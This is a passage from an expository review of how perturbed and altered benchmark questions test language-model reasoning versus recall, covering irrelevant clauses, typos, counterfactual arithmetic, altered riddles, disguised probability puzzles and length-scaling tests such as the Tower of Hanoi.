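Another possible explanation is that the models misjudged what the questioner wanted but otherwise reasoned soundly. School problems rarely include a number for no reason, so a reader may assume that the small kiwis matter and look for a way to use them. This explanation is reasonable when the added statement is ambiguous, but it is weaker for the kiwis, because small ones still count toward the total. A solver who subtracts five simply because the problem mentions five is using a shortcut that works on most school exercises.

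Other researchers reran the test in 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with added clauses, so the researchers had Opus write a new clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. Scores on these fell by about as much as in the original test. The researchers then asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only the 117 questions that passed. On those, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

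In one clause they kept, 4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't change the number of children. In one they rejected, officials later confirmed 3 of Qasim's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A solver would have good reason to adjust Qasim's total after reading that, but the adjusted answer would count as wrong.

The researchers tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple study came out, so newer training can't explain why its large drop disappeared. The choice of clauses must have made the difference. The sample of 117 questions was small, but a 32-point drop would have meant about 37 extra mistakes, which would be hard to miss. A real drop of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

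The replication can't establish that Apple's own clauses were ambiguous, since nobody outside the original group has been able to check them. It also used a language model to filter out clauses that weren't clearly irrelevant, and this may have removed some that would mislead language models but not a careful person. If so, the filter removed part of what the test was meant to measure.

Opus also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If that figure refers to keep-or-reject decisions, the two models agreed on about 73% of the clauses, compared with 61% expected by chance. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection, so the result depends less on one judge. Having several people judge the same clauses independently would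 be a better check.

One result in the original study is harder to explain by ambiguity. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight worked examples that contained irrelevant clauses and whose solutions ignored them. A reader who was unsure whether to use such clauses should have learned from the examples not to. Llama3-8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse, so those two small models probably had trouble ignoring irrelevant information. But the audited questions are good evidence that GPT-4o and the newer models can ignore a clause when it is clearly irrelevant.

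### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Testers can also change how a question looks without changing its content. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight public tests by introducing typos, splitting and merging words, putting quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, adding text such as a persona, and having GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. GPT-4o and human experts checked samples of the altered questions and found all the information needed for the answer in 99.8% of the cases they judged.

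The table gives some of the results for six multiple-choice tests. Each figure is the drop in score, in percentage points, from the ordinary question to the worst alteration of that kind, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Padding around the prompt | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
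| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and missing words make a question harder for people too, so a modest drop in score is not surprising. Llama-3.1-8B's loss of more than 21 points from quotation marks and blank lines is a much clearer sign of fragility, because these would hardly bother a person. The figures somewhat exaggerate the typical effect because they use the worst alteration in each group, and the worst of several scores tends to be low partly by chance.

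In the audit by Reddy M and Karmakar, Llama-3.3-70B lost more than 13 points when GPT-4o paraphrased MMLU questions, possibly because it had memorised the original wording. But in Brittlebench, which also used GPT-4o's paraphrases, the same model lost less than one point on average across six tests, including MMLU. A 13-point loss on MMLU alone would have made the average loss more than two points, unless paraphrasing had improved the model's scores on other tests. The larger loss in the audit may therefore be due more to the particular questions, or to faults in their paraphrases, than to memorisation. Romanou and colleagues warn that a language model's paraphrases may also make questions easier for other models by putting them in more standard language.

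Alterations affect some models more than others, so they can change how models rank. Across six open models, a single alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases. This is a reason for caution when choosing a model by its leaderboard position, but a small shift in scores can be enough to change a ranking. If two models score 80.0% and 80.5% on 1,000 questions, they swap places when the leader's number of correct answers falls by six more than its rival's.

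Rank correlation better shows how much the order changed. It is 1 when the order is unchanged, and with six models it falls to 0.94 when two neighbours swap. Without worked examples in the prompt, padding with quotation marks or blank lines gave average correlations of 0.63 to 0.67, so several models must often have moved. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.87 to 0.91, which is closer to the effect of one or two such swaps.

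Romanou and colleagues also divided the variation in each model's results into parts due to the questions and to their wording. Suppose a tester asks two questions in four wordings each, and the model gets the first question right every time and the second right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the variance of the eight results is 0.1875. The difference between the questions' averages (1 and 0.5) accounts for 0.0625 of this, and changes between wordings of the same question account for the other 0.125, or two thirds of the variance.

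By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variation in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares don't depend on how often the model is wrong. A model that got 99% of its answers right would have a share close to 100% if its few mistakes were scattered across questions and wordings. Romanou and colleagues ran each altered question only once, so they could not fully separate the effect of wording from random variation in the model's output. They therefore treat their figures as an upper limit.

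On the multiple-choice tests, the prompt asked for just the letter of the answer. A model that doesn't know the answer has to guess, and almost any change to the prompt may change a guess. A flipped answer may therefore mean that the model was unsure, rather than that the new wording disrupted a procedure it had. Telling which happened in a particular case may require looking inside the model. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its steps, its average loss from three changes to words fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

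### Getting a whole family right

These tests usually report an average, which doesn't show whether the same model would get the same question right again. The measure pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are right, while pass@k is the chance that at least one is. If a model has a 97% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, its pass@4 is practically 100% and its pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%.

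*Humanity's First Exam*, by the Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), combines repeated attempts with variants that have the same solution, using questions that most people find easy. It contains 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One public example shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

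The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires at least one success, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires consistent success. Their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, while the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

The name "family pass^4" suggests four right answers, but Faisal reports that a model needs sixteen, from four attempts at each of the four prompts. This makes a large difference to what one should expect from a small error rate:

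| Chance that each answer is right | Four right out of four | Sixteen right out of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |

The observed 85.8% should be compared with 61%, the figure expected if mistakes were independent. The models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in relatively few families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, got 97.8% of single tries right. With independent mistakes at that rate, it would have got about 70% of the families right, but it got 92.4%. Someone who assumed four answers per family would compare 85.8% with 88.5% instead, and wrongly conclude that the models were making occasional, unrelated mistakes.

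If 3% of answers were wrong and the mistakes fell at random, about 52 of the 136 families, with sixteen questions each, would contain at least one mistake. A score of 85.8% means that only about 19 did. Roughly one answer in five was wrong within those 19 families, while the model answered everything in the other 117 correctly. The leading models are therefore very dependable on most of these tasks but often fail on a few, rather than having the same small error rate on all of them.

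The family score can't show whether changes to the prompt cause a model's mistakes. Suppose a model makes three mistakes in a family. It might fail one variation on three of its four attempts and always get the others right, which would suggest that something about that variation causes the mistakes. Or it might fail three variations once each, which would suggest that the task itself is difficult for it. The family counts as a failure either way, so a tester needs the results for each prompt to distinguish the two cases.

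The scoring also magnifies occasional mistakes. The researchers ran each prompt six times, according to Faisal, and the usual way to estimate pass^4 from six attempts is to find the share of all possible choices of four in which every answer is right. If the model got one of the six wrong, only five of the 15 choices leave out the mistake, so the estimated pass^4 is one third. That is appropriate if a single mistake would spoil the user's work, but it means a model can get most answers right and still have a low family score.

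Most of the mistakes had little to do with how the models linked steps of reasoning. Images appear in 79 of the 136 families, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), and errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models misjudged positions or directions in a picture, or miscounted objects. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with these tasks than with text and symbols. A model that misreads the colours on a neon sign can reason correctly from that misreading and still answer wrongly.

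The researchers considered an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had gotten it wrong in at least one of four attempts. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The scores' precision is also limited by the number of families, 136, just as GSM-Symbolic's is by its 100 templates. The standard deviation for a model that gets 85.8% of them is about 3 points, so the gap between 92.4% and 80.5% is probably real, while a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. The researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families, which accounts for the clustering of prompts within families.

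A small error rate matters most in work with many steps. Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single tries can fail most tasks that require a long series of correct steps. At 97% per step, the model would fail more than half of 23-step tasks if its mistakes were independent and it had no chance to correct them. The bunching in Humanity's First Exam suggests that real failures would be less evenly spread. The model might almost always complete tasks made up entirely of steps it handles well, but often fail tasks that include a troublesome step.

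People would not get perfect scores on this test either. Faisal reports that the researchers kept an original prompt only if at least three of four people answered it correctly, and that those people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If their mistakes were independent, they would give sixteen right answers in a row only about 21% of the time. Their mistakes are probably clustered, which would make the true figure higher, but we can't tell how much higher from the single-attempt average.

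## Changing a familiar problem so that its usual answer is wrong

Multiplying all the numbers together and then by 52 solves every same-solution variant of the problem about James and his letters. If the question adds that James stops writing after the first week, he writes only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 pages in the year, but this method still gives 624. This is a changed-answer variant, a question that looks like a familiar one but differs in a way that makes the familiar answer or method wrong.

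A model could do worse on a reworded question for many reasons. A variant with a changed answer separates recall from inference better because the two lead to different answers, so the mistakes are informative too. A model that answers 624 has very probably followed the familiar pattern, while one that answers 14 has probably made some other error. Pfungst interpreted mistakes in the same way when the horse Hans signalled 14 as the sum of 3 and 4. A tester should therefore report how many of the wrong answers match the old one, as well as the score.

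### Addition in base 9

The best-known early test of this kind changed the rules of a task rather than a single question. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and, in each, changed an assumption that people normally leave unstated, such as that numbers are in base 10. They called the altered versions counterfactual tasks.

In base 10, "27" means two tens and seven ones. In base 9 it means two nines and seven ones, and the digits only go up to 8. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three ones. Write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. Someone who adds in base 10 out of habit will get 62. (Not every sum is useful here, since 12 + 15 is 27 in both bases.)

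The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums.

| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 might have gotten sums wrong because it didn't understand the instruction, so Wu and colleagues also asked it which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 got 90% of these right. If it had added correctly whenever it understood the base, it would have scored near 90% on the sums too.

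How common a base is explains GPT-4's scores better than how difficult it is. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both probably appear more often in training data than bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may be harder than base 10 because its sums have more digits on average, but base-8 sums have even more, and GPT-4 did far better on those than on base-9 sums. Still, GPT-4 got most of the base-9 sums right after 16 examples, so it could carry out the procedure, at least with help. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

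The size of the drop varied between tasks. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% on logic problems when the premises contradicted common sense. It fell from 73.5% to 24.8% on working out what programs do in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places, GPT-4 judged whether chess openings were legal with 53.6% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

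The base-9 test used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It would be easy to repeat on current models, but nobody seems to have published a repeat. The nearest later result is in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which tested two small reward-trained models on problems with contrary-to-fact rules. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter one. So reward training didn't remove the habit of giving the usual answer in models of that size, though much larger ones may behave differently.

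### Riddles with the trick removed

Well-known riddles suit this check because changing a few words can make the famous answer unnecessary. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 30 riddles from the internet with an altered version that needs no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, the next day.

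The Princeton University researchers asked nine models all 60 questions ten times each. They asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 people three real riddles and three altered ones each, with no time limit.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
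| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the real ones, whereas people did much better. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick. They did respond to the change, using an inventive reading in 82.7% of their answers to real riddles and 49.7% of their answers to altered ones, but people's use of such readings fell further, from 63.3% to 11.6%.

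To measure memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model's continuation matched a riddle, the better the model did on that riddle and the worse it did on the altered version. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the match multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. If a model would otherwise have a 50% chance of getting an altered riddle right, that increase lowers the chance to 43%.

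The study's best evidence that the models were recalling answers is that remembering a riddle was associated with doing worse on its twin, which general ability can't explain. The improvement on the originals is weak evidence by itself, since a stronger model may both remember more riddles and solve more of them. The effect on the twins is fairly modest, though, and remembering a riddle doesn't always lead a model to make the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but scored 51 points higher on the twins.

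The most important limit is that extended reasoning, in which a model writes at length before it answers, was off for every model, according to Fascendini and colleagues. The scores therefore don't show how the same models would do if they could reason first, while people could take as long as they liked. But the researchers explicitly switched extended reasoning off only for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their defaults. Other studies class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model, so the two Gemini Pro models may have reasoned anyway. That might help explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 47.0% of the altered riddles right.

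People also had less to overcome than the models, because almost all of them read the altered riddles without a famous answer in mind. Only eight of their 600 answers came from someone who already knew the riddle, and the researchers discarded those. A test of whether people resist recall better than models do would need participants who know the originals well.

### A Monty Hall problem in which switching loses

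In the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where everything is, opens another door to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car with probability 2/3, which surprises most people when they first hear it.

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) includes a disguised version of the Monty Hall problem with a different prize. Behind three doors are a car and two sheep, one of which belongs to a billionaire who will pay a fortune for its return. The contestant wants the billionaire's sheep and can recognise it, but the host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the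 ordinary one. Should the contestant switch?

To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting probability of each possible first choice by the chance that the host would reveal the ordinary sheep after that choice. Dividing each product by their total, 1/2, gives the new probabilities.

| First choice | Probability at the start | Chance of seeing the ordinary sheep | Product | Probability afterwards |
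|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If the contestant chose the golden sheep, the host can only open the door with the ordinary one. If the contestant chose the ordinary sheep, the host must reveal the golden one, which didn't happen. If the contestant chose the car, the host could have revealed either sheep. Staying therefore wins the golden sheep with probability 2/3.

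As in the classic Monty Hall problem, the car is behind the other closed door with probability 2/3, but this contestant doesn't want the car and so should stay. A model can use the familiar probabilities if it accounts for the changed prize, but several models answered "switch".

The University of Florence researchers tested eight models, each with and without extended reasoning. The average score across these 16 configurations was 0.96 on 50 standard textbook problems and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive ones, including the golden sheep. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive set, at 0.84.

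The gap between 0.96 and 0.59 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two sets aren't matched pairs and the counterintuitive problems may be harder. The sample is also small. If each of the twenty problems is marked either right or wrong, a score of 0.59 has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Avena and colleagues compared more closely matched problems, classic paradoxes and disguised versions with the same probabilistic structure, and found that scores fell by more than 20% on average. Some of the stronger models still recognised the originals, so memory may have helped them on the disguised versions too.

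### Problems that need a new method

In mathematics, a model can also go wrong by reusing a familiar method, even if it doesn't repeat the old answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American school competition questions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each problem, changing as little as possible. The answer changes in both, but the original method still works on the "simple" variant and not on the "hard" one. These are some of the results for the 18 models tested.

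| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Every model did worse on the hard variants. But these need more advanced mathematics by design, so a model with no memory of the originals would also lose points. (The widely quoted drop of 16.49 points for o1-mini is from the simple variant to the hard one. From the original it is 15.8.)

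The mistakes are better evidence. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are picked at random to give presentations, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible trios and 10 consecutive ones, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. That happens in a third of the orders for each consecutive trio, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly listed the new conditions, then reduced them to three people sitting together and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

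Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memory. If 40% is right, memory made o1-mini lose about 9 points on the hard variants (40% of the 21.5% it got wrong), a little over half of its drop. With only 20 answers, the true share could easily be 20% or 60%. For most models, fewer than one in ten wrong answers matched the original problem's answer, so counting only those would have missed much of memory's effect.

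### The car wash and the proverb

Some questions resemble a familiar type without copying a particular question. In a test that spread widely online, the company Opper AI told 53 models that a car wash was nearby and asked whether to walk or drive. Most recommended walking, which is generally good advice for short trips but wrong here because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions like this, five in each of 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The eight models tested averaged 40% in that question's category, where GPT-4o got none right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 73%. Over the whole test, GPT-4o scored 39.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, so newer models make these mistakes much less often.

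*Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2025) describes ProverbIT, a test based on 100 Italian proverbs. The model sees the start of a proverb, four false endings and "None of the other answers", which is always right. In an English equivalent, "Actions speak..." might continue with "prouder than swords" or "at higher volume compared to speech". In a control version, the researchers added the true ending as a further option.

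| Model | True ending among the options | True ending missing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 98% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 99% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without | 94% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 6% |

These models date from mid-2025. Their most common mistake was to choose the ending that meant the same as the true one, so they had usually recognised the proverb but accepted a paraphrase. Mensa and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorised patterns than on understanding. However, "none" is always the correct answer in this test, as it was in the study by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, so the low scores may be partly due to models avoiding that option. The control doesn't rule this out, because avoiding "none" doesn't lower scores there.

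### Misprints and unclear questions

A model may also fail because it treats the change as a typo. If someone sends a famous puzzle with one word changed, a typo is a reasonable guess, and a helpful assistant might answer the question the person probably meant. In that case the model would have misjudged the person's intent rather than failed to reason. But a user who meant every word still gets an answer to a different question, which is worse if the model doesn't mention the correction.

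Reasoning models sometimes notice that a familiar problem has been changed, but explain the change away and give the usual answer. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered the puzzle in which breeding rabbits multiply according to the Fibonacci numbers. They made the first pair permanently infertile, so the population should never grow. One model decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile and worked out the usual sequence. Another question included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated that statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

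Testers can check for this by telling the model that the wording is deliberate and comparing its scores with and without the notice. Mensa and colleagues put such a notice in every ProverbIT question after seeing models assume that the options contained mistakes. The models still made many errors, so suspected typos probably don't explain all of them. But the Tower of Hanoi case shows that a model can also dismiss the notice. Making the change too large to be a slip may work better, for example by mentioning the rabbits' infertility in three different sentences.

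It also helps to check whether the model noticed the change. Jang and colleagues had another language model judge this from the first 15 paragraphs of each response, then calculated accuracy only on the responses in which the model had noticed the new condition. On altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B noticed the condition 82% of the time and got 49% of those responses right. Qwen2.5-32B, a related model without reasoning training, noticed it 76% of the time and got 59% of those right. The margins of error are about 7 points each way, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. Still, both models often answered incorrectly after noticing the change, and misreading can't explain those errors.

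The question may be unclear. In one altered riddle, the year ends on 31 December and the question is when Christmas ends. The answer key gives 25 December, but someone who counts the twelve days of Christmas would give a date in January. Many of the altered riddles also end with a question about how the situation is possible, which suggests that something about it needs explaining.

The remedy is to have people answer the same questions without seeing the answer key. People got 80.5% of the altered riddles right, so most of those can't be hopelessly unclear. The key can also change scores a lot. When Fascendini and colleagues accepted only one official answer to each real riddle, people scored 36.7%, compared with 50.5% when other valid answers also counted. BrainBench has no human scores, and it includes three questions that no model ever got right. The models may share a blind spot, or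 the questions or their official answers may be faulty. A few dozen human answers would probably show which.

### Whether the altered task is harder

Difficulty is easiest to rule out as the cause of a model's failure when the change makes the problem simpler. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) simplifies 97 well-known puzzles. One is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The problem is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

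The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, the other two colours must both reach zero, which makes their difference zero. That is possible only if two of the starting numbers differ by a multiple of 3, and here the differences are 2, 2 and 4.

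The researchers changed the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15. Now every purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. This makes the puzzle almost trivial and changes its answer from no to yes. Models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on such simplified ones, often because they reused steps from the harder solution. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) similarly reports that eleven models were nearly perfect on 25 logic puzzles but did worse than people on 149 altered versions of them.

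A puzzle that is trivial for people could still be hard for a model, so Malek and colleagues added a control. They rewrote 64 of the simplified puzzles in an unfamiliar setting with the same logic. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. Every model tested did better on these versions than on the simplified puzzles that still looked like the originals, so resemblance to the famous puzzles must have caused at least part of the failure.

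This control, which puts the altered puzzles in a new setting, could improve most of the other tests. Suppose a model solves 95% of the original puzzles, 50% of the altered ones, and 80% of the altered ones in a new setting. The familiar appearance then accounts for 30 points of the 45-point drop, and at most 15 could be due to the altered puzzles being harder. Nobody has separated these two causes for MATH-Perturb's hard variants, so the share due to difficulty is unknown.

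### Whether more reasoning would help

A model may also fail because it answers too soon. To test this directly, evaluators can give the same altered questions to the same model with and without extended reasoning or, if that isn't possible, to two closely related models, one with it and one without. The last row shows Jang and colleagues' altered competition problems.

| Test | Models | Without extended reasoning | With it |
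|---|---|---|---|
| ProverbIT | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 40% | 74% |
| ProverbIT | Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% | 73% |
| MATH-Perturb, hard variants | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| BrainBench | GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| BrainBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Altered competition problems | Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 45.8% | 42.5% |

On ProverbIT and MATH-Perturb, reasoning helped more with the altered questions than with the ordinary ones. On ProverbIT, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 27 points when the proverb's true ending was missing, but by only 5 when it was present. Much of the apparent reliance on memory in quick answers may therefore disappear when the model reasons before answering. This is the main reason to be cautious about the riddle scores, which probably understate what the same models can do.

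The gains on BrainBench are too small to support strong conclusions. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 answers to 100 questions imply three, so a gain of 3 points is only nine or ten answers. The results by category are even less certain. In the category with the rental car, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. With five questions and three runs each, that means two more right answers for GPT-5.4 and one fewer for Claude Opus 4.6.

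Extended reasoning should help most when the model has interpreted the question correctly and needs to work through the options, as with the proverbs, and less when it has misinterpreted the question from the start. A model that treats the rabbits as only temporarily infertile can produce pages of reasoning and still give the Fibonacci numbers. Testers can tell these cases apart by raising the reasoning limit in stages. If the score on the altered questions keeps rising towards the score on the originals, the model needed more reasoning. If it levels off well below that, and most of the remaining wrong answers are the usual answers to the originals, recall is the more likely cause.

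## Making the same kind of problem longer

Someone who can multiply three-digit numbers can multiply ten-digit ones by the same method, though with more room for slips. A length test keeps the rules of a problem fixed, makes the problem larger in stages, and records how the score falls. A model that has learned the procedure should keep solving the problems as they grow, apart from slips, while one that relies on having seen similar cases should fail once the problems outgrow its training data. The small models that Zhao and colleagues trained on four-letter strings failed such a test as soon as the strings had five letters.

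The exception for slips makes length tests hard to interpret, because in a long enough problem slips alone will ruin almost every answer.

### Multiplication as a graph of steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) treats each problem as a graph of steps. To work out 7 × 49, you multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write the 3 and carry the 6. Then you multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and put 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. Each intermediate number is a point in the graph, with arrows coming from the numbers it depends on. Longer numbers give a larger graph, and the length of its longest path is the number of steps that have to be done one after another.

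GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell towards zero on larger ones. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, GPT-3 answered new questions of the same sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step.

One explanation they offer is that the models match parts of a problem to parts they have seen. Pieces of a new problem's graph had appeared in the training data more often when a model got the problem right than when it got it wrong. The other explanation is that some parts of an answer need very little work. The last digit of a product, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The training data had no four-digit by two-digit multiplications, and 82.3% of the right answers to these came with at least one mistake in the written steps.

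The other explanation is compounding error. Suppose each step has a probability ε of introducing an error and a probability c of correcting an existing error by luck. Dziri and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct final answer has an upper limit, which falls exponentially towards c/(c + ε) as the number of steps grows. If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, a very long calculation will be correct at most about 9% of the time.

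That proof applies to any solver that sometimes makes mistakes and doesn't check its work, including a person who understands multiplication perfectly. A falling score therefore can't by itself show that a model is matching patterns. The experiment with GPT-3 is better evidence, because accuracy broke down at the limit of the problem sizes it was trained on, and compounding error doesn't explain why it would break down there.

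### How small slips add up

The dispute over length tests centres on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the solver moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length without adding a new rule.

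Suppose a model uses this method and makes each move correctly 99.73% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, its chance of solving the puzzle is 0.9973 raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.002% |

Adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success. On a graph of score against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse around 8 or 9, although the model works the same way at every size.

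A small gain in accuracy per move can let a model solve much longer problems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if accuracy per step is a constant p, the chance of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, raising p from 99.73% to 99.93% would move the 50% point from 8 disks to 10, though the difference would be hard to notice on a test of single moves.

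But real slip rates are not constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and the facts, so the task tested only execution, meaning carrying out steps already decided on. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

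One cause was the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models made more errors afterwards, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and they could execute far more steps in one response. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps. Its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

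Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant slip rate fits the data poorly. They propose that tiny errors build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the earlier tokens that matter, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, r for the noise and q for the number of directions an error can plausibly take. When q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task.

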